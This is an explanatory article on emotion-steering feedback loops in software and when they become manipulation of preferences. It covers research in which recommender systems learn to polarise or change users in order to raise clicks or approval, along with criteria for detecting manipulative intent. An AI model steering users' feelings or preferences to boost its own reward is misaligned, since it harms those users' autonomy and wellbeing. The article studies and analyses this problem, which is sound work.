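# When Steering a User's Emotions Becomes Manipulation of Preferences

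## What is a closed loop that steers a person's feelings?

A closed loop is a system that measures the result of its own action and uses the measurement to choose its next action. A thermostat, for example, reads the temperature of a room, compares it with a setting, and switches the heating on or off, which changes the temperature it reads next. Some software does the same with people. It measures how a person feels, or a proxy for the feeling, and keeps adjusting what the person hears, sees or plays to change the feeling. Researchers call how a person feels at a given moment *affect*, and usually describe it by valence (how pleasant the feeling is) and arousal (how activated the person is).

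Laboratories have built such systems to calm people down or keep them alert. Commercial products can have the same structure, such as games that adjust their difficulty and feeds that adjust their content, though these mostly measure clicks or minutes rather than feelings. Both kinds of system can benefit people or keep them at a screen longer than they would choose on reflection, and the mechanism looks much the same in either case.

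### One turn of the loop

In *Follow your heart*, Liu, Hu and Rauterberg (2015) built a music player for long flights that uses the passenger's heart rate to select what to play next. It has five parts.

A sensor film under the seat cover measures the passenger's heart rate. From this measurement and the passenger's age, the software estimates a state: heart rate too low, normal or too high. For an adult, normal is 60 to 100 beats a minute. The researchers treat a rate outside the normal range as a sign of stress, so the estimate is a guess about a feeling, based on heart rate. The objective is to keep the heart rate in the normal range. To do this, a rule uses the estimate to choose a playlist meant to slow the heart if it is too fast, speed it up if it is too slow, or otherwise hold it steady. Among suitable songs, the rule favours genres the passenger likes. The action is playing the list.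 The music may or may not change the heart rate, and the loop starts again with a new reading when the passenger next wants music.

Passengers who dislike the suggestion can decline it and choose songs themselves. The software adds 0.1 to a genre's weight whenever the passenger plays it and subtracts 0.1 whenever the passenger declines it.

Liu and colleagues tested the player on twelve people in a simulated overnight flight from Amsterdam to Shanghai, six with its recommendations and six without. Spells of fast heart rate averaged 6.5 seconds with the recommendations and 13.9 without, and spells of slow heart rate averaged 6.9 and 14.8. The group with recommendations also scored lower on a stress questionnaire. But the researchers treated some 3,500 spells from twelve people as if they were independent. A flight attendant filled in the questionnaire for anyone who was asleep, and in the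 small hours more people were asleep in the group with recommendations. Another stress measure, based on variation in the timing of heartbeats, showed no significant difference until the researchers dropped the night-time readings that sleep had disturbed. The experiment shows that people can build such a loop, but it is weak evidence that the loop calms anyone.

### Holding a target and maximising a number

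The objective matters most for what follows, and it doesn't depend on the sensor. Oliver and Kreger-Stickles's *PAPA* describes a player that also chooses the next song from the body's response, but to help people reach exercise goals, so a faster heart rate may be the aim.

Closed loops also differ in whether they aim for a target or a maximum. A loop with a target is designed to keep the measured quantity close to a set value, and it has nothing to correct when the two match. A loop that maximises is designed to make the quantity as large as possible, so no value is enough. Fairclough, in *A Closed-Loop Perspective on Human-Computer Symbiosis*, says that somebody must define a state for every loop of this kind to bring about or avoid, and his examples include both types of objective. A system that monitors mental workload holds it at a moderate level, since too much endangers performance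 and safety. An instruction to promote engagement in a game, meaning how much a person uses it, sets no such level, and he warns that the player may play too long and end up tired and short of sleep.

Suppose the airline kept the seat sensor and the songs but changed the objective to minutes of music played per flight. The original player would change nothing once a passenger's heart rate was 75 beats a minute. The new one could still increase its total by keeping that passenger awake to listen. And if agitated passengers listened longer than calm ones, the highest-scoring rule would be one that agitated them.

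A loop's target is not necessarily safe, because someone other than the person being steered may choose it. Fairclough gives the example of a loop for raising productivity in a company, which could benefit the directors at the employees' expense. By contrast, the University of Groningen (2012) described a music player that lets the listener set the goal, so someone who feels melancholy and wants to stay that way gets melancholy music. Salah and El Ali, in *Affective User Interfaces*, reserve the term "digital emotion regulation" for cases like this, where people deliberately use technology to move from their current state toward a goal state.

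### Reading a feeling

The most direct way to find out how people feel is to ask them. In one common questionnaire, people rate twenty words such as "proud" and "jittery" on a five-point scale. The Affect Grid is quicker: people mark one square on a nine-by-nine grid of pleasantness and activation. Salah and El Ali point out that people vary in how well they judge their own states, and that they adjust their answers to fit the image they want to give. Reports about the past also grow less accurate over time, and a system that needs a reading every few minutes would have to keep interrupting people.

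Sensors avoid the interruption. They can measure heart rate and the skin's electrical conductance continuously, and these signals are hard to fake. But they mostly track arousal, so the seat's readings may be the same for a passenger enjoying a thriller and one frightened by turbulence. Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues (2025), in *Associations between ecological momentary assessment and passive sensor data*, had 781 students wear a Garmin smartwatch for three months and regularly report how they felt. One of the researchers, Eiko Fried, said in remarks relayed by Gizmodo that the correlation between reported stress and the watch's readings was "basically zero". Fried said this was no surprise, because heart rate also goes up with joy and sexual arousal. *Assessing Stress Level Scores Against Wearables-Driven Physiological Measurements* (2025) found that heart rate had the strongest link to reported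 stress of the bodily signals it compared, while Garmin's ready-made stress score predicted little. So heart rate probably carries some information about stress, but not enough to tell how one person feels at one moment.

Brain signals have not solved the problem of detecting emotion either. *A Minimalist Brain-Computer Musical Interface for Real-Time Emotion-Driven Sonification* (2026) describes a loop that turns readings from two forehead electrodes into music, but states that its data do not show successful decoding of emotion.

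Software can also estimate a person's feelings from what they write, either by counting emotional terms or by having a language model label the whole passage. This takes longer stretches of material than voice analysis does, but a conversational product already has that material.

Most commercial loops rely on behaviour, meaning what people play, skip, click and come back to. They use it as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something nobody can measure directly, as session length stands in for enjoyment. Behaviour is easy to collect. Liu and colleagues note that inferring tastes from use spares people the effort of giving ratings and yields large amounts of data. The mood-steering player in *MeloTune* (2026) uses only track data, plays and skips, and an optional mood entry, because those are what an ordinary phone app has. Behaviour also suits platforms' commercial aims. According to Franklin,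 Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, platforms design recommender systems (the software that chooses which items to show each user) to get people to click, buy and stay longer. Platforms have also largely dropped users' own ratings, which predicted behaviour less well. Clicks are a proxy only for someone who cares whether the user had a good time, and are hardly one for a company whose aim is the clicks themselves.

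The signal a loop measures can differ widely from what the person feels. A listener who falls asleep with the music on, for example, still logs a long session. A loop can also steer feelings without estimating them. Ho and Ho (2024), in *Emotional AI as affective artifacts*, describe people who turn to a recommended feed for comfort after stress at work, and others who log out of their account when someone asks to use their YouTube app, to keep their recommendations stable. The feed needs only a record of what they watched. It will fill with whichever clips keep them watching longest, whether soothing or infuriating.

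### Fast loops and slow loops

The flight player adapts to one person during one journey. Fairclough describes how such a loop can also learn. Software detects that a user is frustrated and offers help. It then checks whether the frustration has gone down and, if not, tries something else, such as calming music. Over many sessions, the software rates each response by how well it worked on this user and chooses the better ones more often. Its choices may seem erratic to the user at first, but they become more suitable as it learns. Over the years, the software has to revise its model as the person ages or grows tired of old favourites.

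The company itself runs a much slower loop. Staff release two versions of a product to two groups of users, compare a number such as the share who return within a week, keep the version that scored higher, and start again. All five parts are present, but the measurement is an average over thousands of people, the action is a new release, and one turn may take weeks. Staff need not measure or consider anyone's feelings. If one version brings more people back because it leaves them slightly anxious, staff will keep it and may never find out why it scored higher. Years of such tests can shape even a product that never adapts to anyone during use.

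A slow loop can also set the target of a fast one. Suppose the airline tried several heart-rate ranges on different flights and kept whichever sold the most drinks. To a passenger, the player would still look like a thermostat, holding heart rate within a range, but the airline would be choosing that range between flights to maximise drink sales.

### Feelings, preferences and manipulation

People who worry about these systems often treat changing how someone feels, changing what someone wants, and manipulating someone as the same thing. Distinguishing them requires a definition of wanting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparison, in which a person prefers X to Y. Liking calm music more than loud music is a preference, but feeling calm is not, because it involves no comparison.

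A person's preferences are usually identified from what they say when asked (stated preferences) or from what they choose (revealed preferences). If someone takes X when Y was also available, an observer infers that they rank X at least as high as Y. The two methods can disagree, and neither is reliable. Answers change with the wording of the question, and people can choose things that aren't in their interest. In *How are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) name conditions that make such choices more likely: passive choice, complexity, limited experience, marketing by third parties, and trade-offs between now and later. A late-night video feed meets several of these conditions. Franklin and colleagues also cite a formal result by Armstrong and Mindermann that observation alone cannot establish both what people prefer and how rationally they pursue it. Someone who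 starts a fifth video at two in the morning may love the videos or may be failing to stop. The viewing log fits both explanations, and choosing between them requires an assumption about what is good for the viewer.

People also have preferences about their preferences, called meta-preferences. A common example is a smoker who prefers smoking to not smoking but wishes he didn't. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues that recommenders should learn meta-preferences too, in order to respect users' autonomy. Franklin and colleagues agree that meta-preferences matter, but hold that a faint wish to be a different sort of person should not automatically override a strong desire.

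Emotional change, preference change and manipulation can each happen without the other two. A passenger asks for the heart-rate playlist and calms down, but she leaves the plane with the same tastes and plans, and nobody has manipulated her. A shopper reads that fluoride prevents cavities and comes to prefer fluoride toothpaste. This is the Stanford Encyclopedia's example of preference change through belief, and it requires no change of mood and no trickery. (Some economists would say that only his information changed, and that his underlying preference was for healthy teeth all along.) A subscriber overlooks a small, already ticked box that renews her plan for a year. Her feelings and preferences stay the same, yet on most accounts the company has manipulated her by exploiting her inattention, although philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. Her renewal would also appear in the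 company's records as a revealed preference for another year.

Franklin and colleagues define preference far more broadly than the comparative definition does, as any mental process, conscious or automatic, that produces a sense of liking or disliking. On their definition, many changes of mood are already changes of preference, so the calmed passenger is a less clear example of a change in feeling alone. They want a definition that covers what several disciplines study, including automatic states such as habits and emotional reactions. Because the comparative definition separates feelings from preferences, it requires evidence that a change in one has led to a change in the other, while the broader definition makes much of that link true by definition.

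## How can optimising a feeling change what a person wants?

A system optimised to raise a metric over many sessions can do so by giving people more of what they already respond to, or by changing how they respond. If changed users produce a higher score, a good enough optimiser will tend to change its users, even if nobody planned it. Simple arithmetic shows how this happens, and the same problem arises when designers maximise users' approval instead of the time they spend.

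### Ten sessions with a feed

Suppose a feed shows one item per session, chosen from two, and aims to maximise minutes of use. The user starts out calm. The soothing item keeps the user for 12 minutes and leaves them calm. The provoking item keeps a calm user for only 8 minutes but makes them restless, and it keeps a restless user for 20 minutes.

Software that plans one session ahead will show a soothing item, because it brings in 12 minutes and a provoking item brings in only 8. If the software plans ten sessions ahead, it will provoke the user instead. Ten soothing items bring in 120 minutes, while ten provoking items bring in 188, with 8 in the first session and 20 in each of the other nine. Making the user restless loses four minutes in the first session and gains eight in every session after that, so it brings in more time even over two sessions (28 minutes against 24).

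Computer scientists call a problem of this form a Markov decision process. It has a set of states (here, calm and restless), a set of actions (the two items), a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward function that gives each step a number (here, minutes). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The best policy has the highest expected total reward over a chosen number of steps, called the horizon. In reinforcement learning, software finds a good policy by trial and error, without knowing the transition rule in advance, so it could learn to provoke the user from a viewing record alone.

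### When the user's ratings change too

The mood that a feed produces may change how the user rates it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the Markov decision process to cover this. In its dynamic-reward version, the person has a "cognitive state", which includes anything that affects how they evaluate the system's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the system's actions can move the person from one state to another. The same action can therefore receive different scores depending on the person's cognitive state.

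In the feed example, let the calm user rate a soothing item +2 and a provoking item −1. Let the restless user rate a provoking item +3 and a soothing item 0. Over ten sessions, the totals are:

| Who or what does the scoring | Ten soothing items | Ten provoking items |
|---|---|---|
| The clock, in minutes | 120 | 188 |
| The calm self the user started as | 20 | −10 |
| The self of each moment | 20 | 26 |
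| The self at the end | 20 | 30 |

The user's initial, calm self rates soothing far higher. But when the user rates each session as it happens, provoking gets the higher total, because the user objects once and then approves nine times. These ratings are honest and the feed hides nothing, so maximising honest approval can still reward changing the user. Provoking takes longer to come out ahead on approval than it does on minutes. The two totals are equal after four sessions, at 8 points each, and provoking pulls ahead in the fifth.

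The user now ranks the two items in the opposite order, so their preference has changed under the comparative definition, though perhaps only while the restlessness lasts. Carroll and colleagues doubt that every passing state, such as being full after breakfast, should count as a change in the reward function. But methods that infer rewards from people's behaviour mix such states with lasting preferences, and Carroll and colleagues consider the two very hard to separate.

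The total of 26 also depends on counting a point given when restless as equal to a point given when calm. If restless people give higher scores, and their +3 means no more than a calm person's +2, the ten provoking items are worth 17 points and soothing again has the higher total. Philosophers and economists dispute whether anyone can compare a person's scores across time in this way.

Even if the ratings of a person's present and future selves are comparable, we can't tell from the ratings which self is right. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. Bob as he is now rates this at −100, and Bob the believer rates it at +100 each time, so adding up his ratings at each step favours converting him if there are three or more steps. In another, a fitness assistant can nudge Diana, who is tired and scrolling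 on the couch, to exercise. Tired Diana rates the nudge at −100 and energised Diana rates it at +100. The two cases are mathematically identical, so a formula that uses only the ratings has to treat them alike, even though many people would object to what happens to Bob and welcome what happens to Diana.

A defender of moment-by-moment scoring might reply that −100 is too small if Bob dreads becoming a believer. Carroll and colleagues answer that if Bob can strengthen his objection until it outweighs the approval of the believer he would become, the believer can raise his approval in turn, and so on without end.

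### Whose ratings should count?

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose ratings they use. Scoring each moment by the person's ratings at that moment is the closest match to recommenders that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks. Scoring everything by the final self ignores the ratings of the person's earlier selves, though it has some appeal because people often understand an experience better afterwards. Under this objective, provoking earns 30 points in the feed example because the one objection disappears, and a single step is enough to make converting Bob optimal.

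A system scored by the user's initial self gains nothing from changing the user's ratings, because it never consults the later ones. In the feed example, this scoring leads the software to soothe the user. But if the software learned the ratings on a day when the user was restless, it would provoke the user in all ten sessions, even if the user calmed down unaided. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Their example is a therapy chatbot that keeps encouraging the unhealthy thinking its client endorsed at the start. The initial self may also want things that change the person. Derek, a character they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves the initial Derek will push him into poetry and keep him there even though he is unhappy.

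Another objective judges outcomes by what the person would have come to want without the system. This allows people's preferences to move on from their initial ratings, but it gives the system no reason to help them change for the better in ways they wouldn't have managed alone. It doesn't protect Derek either. He would have kept dreaming of poetry without the system, so he still ends up a poet. A stricter objective judges each moment by what the person wants at that moment, but requires the system to leave their development exactly as it would have been. That rules out a therapist's influence as well as a manipulator's, and in most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, doing nothing is the only optimal policy left.

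A designer could instead cut the horizon to a single step, so that the software doesn't count any later benefit of changing someone. This works for a calm user of the feed, but a user who arrives restless gets a provoking item every time, which keeps them there for 20 minutes instead of 12. Some kinds of influence also bring an immediate reward. Clickbait gets a click now and loses trust later, so one-step software keeps choosing it, while software with a longer horizon can learn to stop. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. But longer horizons bring back the ten-session problem. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that if a change in a person is permanent, and the average rating per step afterwards is higher than any policy could achieve without the change, then a long enough horizon makes the change optimal.

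Designers can also treat one version of the user as the right judge, such as the calm user or energised Diana. That is fine if they choose well, but it leaves the original question of how to choose unanswered. Derek's case shows that serving one fixed version can still change the person.

The last objective, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, lets the system act only if every self the person could become would rate the outcome at least as highly as the outcome of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one where no alternative would be better for one self without being worse for another. For both Bob and Diana, the only policy that passes is doing nothing.

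In the feed, the result depends on what "doing nothing" means. If it means an empty screen that both selves rate 0, a feed of four soothing and six provoking items passes the test, with 2 points from the calm self and 18 from the restless one. The calm self's gains from the soothing items outweigh its losses from the provoking ones. If it means a feed of soothing items, a single provoking item leaves the calm self worse off, so only an all-soothing feed passes. Carroll and colleagues face the same choice in their clickbait example, where they treat ordinary news as doing nothing and call that somewhat arbitrary. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), which proposes limits on how far and how fast a system may shift preferences, also measures the shift against a baseline, and notes that the right baseline varies with culture and stage of life.

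These examples prove that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. They assume the designer knows every self's ratings exactly, so better measurement of approval would not remove the difficulty. The model also has no direct way to express a meta-preference, such as whether Bob, who can rate conspiracy content, wants to become someone who likes it.

### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, asked whether recommenders would learn strategies of this kind. They began with a causal influence diagram, which shows what affects what in a decision problem. Squares stand for the system's decisions, circles for variables in the world, and diamonds for rewards. Arrows run from causes to effects. In the simplest diagram of a recommender, an arrow runs from each recommendation to the record of the user's clicks, and another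 from that record to the reward.

That diagram also needs a circle for the user's interests and opinions, which the system cannot observe. Imagine two students who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, one because she cares about politics and the other because his friends are in the photos. Their records are identical, but she is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. Recommendations can also change users' interests and opinions in ways that bring more clicks, which gives the system another route to reward. When a variable lies on a route from decision to reward, researchers say that the system has an instrumental control incentive over it.

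Kasirzadeh and Evans call tampering *learnable* when the system can affect the user's interests and would gain reward by doing so. A system *exploits* tampering when its policy differs from the one the same training would have produced if recommendations did not affect the user's interests. Carroll and colleagues use a broader test, which covers any objective whose best policies all change how the person's ratings develop, even if the change is a side effect that brings no reward.

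Kasirzadeh and Evans tested whether software would exploit the opportunity by simulating a recommender that makes 30 recommendations to a user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns a point for each click. They created five users with different tastes. The strongly left-wing user, for example, had a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. They also added a polarisation rule, under which seeing a right-wing article tended to raise a left-wing user's chance of clicking on left-wing articles, up to a limit of 75%, and the reverse held for right-wing users. The rule draws loosely on studies in which exposure to opposing views increased polarisation. The recommender used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state.

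The trained recommender showed left-wing users centrist and left-wing articles for roughly the first quarter of the 30 recommendations, which revealed their leanings. In the second quarter it showed them mostly right-wing articles, although they seldom clicked on these. In the second half it showed them left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often. Right-wing users got the reverse. The centrist, for whom the researchers had written no polarisation rule, got recommendations that matched their initial tastes. The recommender used the same strategy with new users who were not part of its training.

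The software found the rule and used it, but how much it gained by doing so is unclear. A crude comparison policy, which recommended at random for the first ten items and then stuck with the most successful source, earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because the software kept converging on tampering when other policies would have done about as well. But about a third of the random recommendations came from the opposing side, so the comparison policy also polarised its users by chance, and its score includes any reward it gained from that. The researchers also chose a simple form of Q-learning that provably converges on the best policy. Industrial recommenders mostly use versions with neural networks, which lack that guarantee, and choose among far more than three sources.

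### Hidden incentives

A recommender that only predicts the next click does no planning, but *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that this may not stop it from changing what its users want. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when a system changes the data it will later receive. A news recommender scored on the accuracy of its click predictions can improve its score by predicting better or by making its users more predictable. It might do the latter by changing what its existing users like or by changing who its users are. For instance, an outlet that publishes inflammatory articles may drive moderate readers away and keep those with extreme views.

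Software has an incentive to cause such a shift whenever the shift would raise its score. The incentive stays hidden if the training method gives the software no way to learn from it. Krueger and colleagues found that changing the training method can reveal a hidden incentive even when the objective stays the same. In their simplest test, a program predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so zero is the best prediction for each. But predicting more than 0.5 for one makes the other less variable in the next round, and so easier to predict. Programs with ordinary training didn't use this trick. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the programs often used the trick.

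The same could happen with the feed. Suppose a company runs twenty versions of it, each planning one session ahead, and one provokes users by mistake. After ten sessions, users have spent 188 minutes each on that version and 120 on the others, so the company copies it. The company has chosen a version by its results over ten sessions, even though each version plans only one ahead. Product testing does much the same thing more slowly.

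A company can miss the damage if it counts only the users who stay. If half the users left for good after their first provoking item, average use would fall to 98 minutes per person who started, well below 120, but the average among the remaining users would still be 188.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender, assuming that showing a topic always increased users' interest in it and that users came back more often if they liked the top article. Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner, but also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of user remained. This faster change appeared only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that less accurate ones couldn't exploit the incentive. The researchers tried moving each program between environments so that it couldn't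 benefit from changes it had made itself. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

All these results depend on a rule that researchers wrote for how people change. If opposing articles made users milder, the same Q-learning program would have no incentive to polarise anyone. Krueger and colleagues stress that users shift in their simulation "by construction", and Kasirzadeh and Evans call their model of polarisation greatly simplified. Simulations like these can show that software will exploit such a rule, but not whether real people follow it, how strongly, or whether the effect lasts after they close the app. A simulated user also can't reflect on the change and say whether they mind. Answering those questions takes studies of people using real feeds.

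### Wanting without liking

Research on addiction suggests one way real people might change. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) distinguishes "wanting" something from liking it. "Wanting" is a pull toward a thing, often triggered by a cue such as the sight of drug equipment, and it can occur without conscious desire. Liking is the pleasure of having the thing. On this account, dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, drives "wanting" but not liking. Rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in the relevant brain regions never ate voluntarily, but still showed the usual facial signs of pleasure when researchers put a sweet solution in their mouths.

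Robinson and Berridge's theory, first proposed in 1993, holds that repeated, intermittent use of a drug makes the dopamine system more reactive in vulnerable people. Cues then trigger increasingly strong "wanting", while the pleasure stays the same or declines. In a ten-year study of people who misused alcohol, those who developed alcohol use disorder reported wanting alcohol more over time, while their liking for it stayed high and stable. Treatment for Parkinson's disease provides more direct evidence about dopamine. Up to 45% of patients on drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors may develop strong new urges, for example to gamble, shop or use the internet.

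If something similar happened with a feed, repeated feelings could change what a person chooses without changing what they enjoy. Each provoking item would excite the user, the app's icon would become a cue, and the user would open the app more often. Uncertainty might strengthen the effect. Rats are drawn more strongly to a cue that predicts a reward half the time than to one that always does, and a feed in which only some items are good is similarly uncertain.

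In that case, the restless user might still stay for 20 minutes with a provoking item but rate it −1, as the calm user does. Ten provoking items would still bring in 188 minutes, but their total moment-by-moment approval would now be −10, against 20 for soothing ones. Software would therefore provoke the user if it maximised minutes but soothe them if it maximised approval. Maximising honest ratings would protect a user whose "wanting" alone had grown, but not one who had come to like provoking items.

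Whether the theory applies to feeds is uncertain. Wanting and liking generally go together, except in special cases such as addiction, according to *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures*. Robinson and Berridge proposed their theory for drugs, and they emphasise that only some people are vulnerable. For example, 25 to 40% of people who try heroin become addicted. Robinson and Berridge now think the theory also covers some behavioural addictions, partly because gambling cues trigger stronger brain responses in compulsive gamblers than in other people. But such comparisons don't show whether gambling made the brain more reactive or whether people with more reactive brains took up gambling.

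Rival theories explain addiction through habit or through relief from distress, and *Frustration brake failure hypothesis of substance use disorders* argues that Robinson and Berridge's account is useful but neglects frustration. So a restless user may stay on the feed for 20 minutes because "wanting" has grown, because opening the app has become automatic, or because the feed briefly relieves the restlessness. In the last case, the user could honestly rate a provoking item +3 even though the feed caused the restlessness.

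## What criteria have been proposed for calling such steering manipulation?

The feed in the example could be manipulating its restless user even though nobody lies to them or stops them from closing the app. Philosophers usually reserve the word "manipulation" for influence that is neither rational persuasion, which gives people reasons, nor coercion, which leaves them only one acceptable option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) illustrates this kind of influence with Irving, who wants Tonya to do X when she plans to do Y. He could exaggerate the advantages of X, make her feel guilty about Y, play on her fears, nag her, or threaten to sulk. People call all of these manipulation, but they work in very different ways, and most proposed criteria fit some much better than others.

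### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. Subliminal advertising would be a clear case if it could make viewers buy a drink because of a message they never noticed. People can't weigh or refuse an influence they don't know about, so they lose autonomy, meaning control over their own decisions. Susser and colleagues consider this a deeper harm than any money lost.

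The best-known counterexample is the guilt trip. In *(Online) manipulation*, Klenk (2021) takes a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a holiday in New York. Her father thinks the city is too dangerous and keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, knowing this will make her feel guilty. She cancels, even though she can see what her father is doing. In an online version, Zaire, a marketing expert, sees more and more adverts for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows why they appear and tries to ignore them, but starts to wonder whether she should have children after all.

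Klenk also objects that, if manipulation must be hidden, it disappears as soon as the target sees through it. A car dealer's appeal to vanity would manipulate an inattentive buyer but not an alert one. Governments might then prefer teaching users to be alert over restraining companies. Changing "hidden" to "meant to be hidden" would solve this problem but still exclude the case of Janice's father, who hides neither his method nor his aim.

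A defender of the hidden-influence view can reply that open pressure is not manipulation. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) argues that influence people know about is persuasion if they accept it and coercion if they don't. The claim about coercion is hard to believe, because the same paper describes coercion as cutting someone's acceptable choices down to one, and Janice could still have gone to New York. So covertness is probably common in manipulation and a good reason to object to it, but not necessary for it.

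Steering can also be partly hidden. A user may know that software picks the items in a feed, and even that it picks them to take up people's time, without knowing that it does this by making them restless.

### Interference with reasoning

Another long-standing idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this covers hypnosis and subliminal messages but none of Irving's tactics, because Tonya still deliberates. Extending it to any non-rational influence makes it too broad, since it then covers graphic warnings about smoking, moral appeals to imagine oneself in another person's place, and dressing smartly for a job interview. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers counting some emotional appeals as rational, but we would then need a separate way to identify them, which the definition was supposed to provide.

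Other philosophers hold that manipulation damages reasoning without bypassing it. According to Massimo Renzo, manipulators exploit people's ability to respond to reasons to make them respond badly, either by doing the wrong thing or by doing the right thing for the wrong reason. This account fits Irving's tactics better, but it requires deciding which reasons count. For someone watching videos late at night, the relevant reasons could come from what they want at that moment, what they want overall, or what is good for them.

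Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, defines manipulative action by the influencer's purpose. He proposes that beliefs should be true and relevant, desires should match what the person thinks they have most reason to do, and emotions should suit the situation. An influencer acts manipulatively when they try to move someone away from these ideals, as the influencer understands them. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago manipulates Othello when he makes him jealous by suggesting that his wife is unfaithful, which Iago knows is false. Someone who describes starving children in vivid detail, so that the listener feels as sad as the speaker thinks the suffering deserves, is not manipulating anyone. The same technique can be manipulative or not, depending on which way the influencer means to move the other person.

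Noggle models manipulation on lying, which depends on what the speaker believes. He accepts the awkward result that a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear doesn't manipulate his listeners, because he thinks the fear is justified, though we can condemn him on other grounds. Janice's father wouldn't count as manipulating her either, since in Barnhill's story he sincerely thinks she ought to feel guilty. The test is even harder to apply to software, because a feed has no opinion about how restless its user should be, and its designers may never have thought about it.

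Klenk proposes a criterion that doesn't require such an opinion, defining manipulation as careless influence. Someone aims to manipulate a person if they want the person to do, think or feel something and choose a method without caring whether it reveals to the person any reasons there may be for it. A car dealer can care whether a buyer needs a car and still manipulate, if he would have used the same pitch even if it showed the buyer nothing about that need. The criterion fits the slow company loop well, because staff who keep whichever version brings people back, without asking why it does, disregard whether it shows users any reasons to return.

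This criterion covers a great many loops that steer feelings, which is a drawback because something else has to separate the good ones from the bad. Klenk treats manipulation as morally neutral in itself and says that parents often manipulate young children permissibly. By this criterion, the heart-rate player on the plane manipulates even a passenger who asked it to calm them down, because slow music reveals no reason to be calm.

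### Weaknesses and harm

One proposed criterion is exploiting vulnerability. In 1978 the philosopher Joel Rudinow defined manipulation as influence by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. The weakness may be lasting or temporary, such as loneliness or desperation about money. Some tactics create the weakness they exploit. An insult that shakes someone's confidence makes the next insult more effective, and the first provoking item in the feed produces the restlessness the other nine depend on.

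But people can also use a weakness for someone's good. Noggle gives the example of a psychologist who uses conditioning to give patients desires that match their own view of what they have reason to do. And some weaknesses affect choices whatever anyone does. A surgeon has to describe an operation as having either a 90% survival rate or a 10% death rate, and some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to agree when they hear the survival rate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against treating this as an excuse. The fact that people on a crowded train will bump into each other anyway doesn't entitle a job candidate to bump a rival out of the door on the way to the interview. The bump is objectionable because one candidate gains at the other's expense, which suggests that exploitation involves harm as well as weakness.

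Harm alone can't define manipulation, though. Suppose Tonya has left an abusive partner and is tempted to go back, and Irving uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. She benefits, but an honest way to help her would have been better. Honest advice can also cause harm without being manipulative.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of harm. Process harm is the disrespect of deliberately bypassing or weakening someone's ability to reason, and it occurs even if the attempt fails. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt succeeds and leaves the person worse off. The Google DeepMind researchers studied 10,101 people. They estimated process harm by counting manipulative cues in the AI model's messages. For outcome harm, they compared changes in beliefs and behaviour among people who talked to the model with changes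 among people who only read information cards. The number of cues did not consistently predict the size of these changes, so one cannot safely infer the effects from the tactics. The outcome measure is also not a direct measure of harm, because it counts a change of mind whether a good argument or a bad one produced it.

### Four axes for measurement

Carroll and colleagues sort definitions of manipulation along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They are mainly concerned with systems that manipulate people in ways no designer planned, so they ask how each axis could be measured without relying on a designer to admit to manipulation.

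Researchers can look for incentives to influence people with the causal influence diagrams described earlier, though it is often unclear what the circles and arrows should be. A system's objective alone doesn't show whether it will manipulate people. A language model trained to imitate internet text may pick up manipulative ways of talking because the text contains them. A system with an incentive to influence people may also not manipulate them, because it may never discover that influencing them helps it achieve its objective.

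The intent criterion is harder to apply to software. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that runs product tests by itself and could end up with a set of features that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them deliberately. Some philosophers conclude that manipulation needs no intent. Others call such software only "manipulation-like" or blame its designers for carelessness.

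Carroll and colleagues instead define intent in a way that makes no claim about minds. A system intends an effect if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective through that effect. They discuss several ways to make this precise. Under one of them, a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe when the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. Checking for foresight requires access to the system's model of the world, and language models and many other systems don't have one in a readable form.

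Another method avoids this by changing how the system's actions affect people and checking whether its behaviour changes. Suppose engineers retrain the ten-session feed on simulated users who never become restless from provoking items. These users spend less time on the feed when it shows provoking items than when it shows soothing ones, so it switches to soothing items. Its earlier choice therefore depended on the effect on mood, which is evidence of intent in this sense. A feed that plans one session ahead also provokes users who arrive restless, but it would show them the same item even if the item had no effect on anyone's mood. By this test, it does not intend to cause restlessness, even though it benefits from it.

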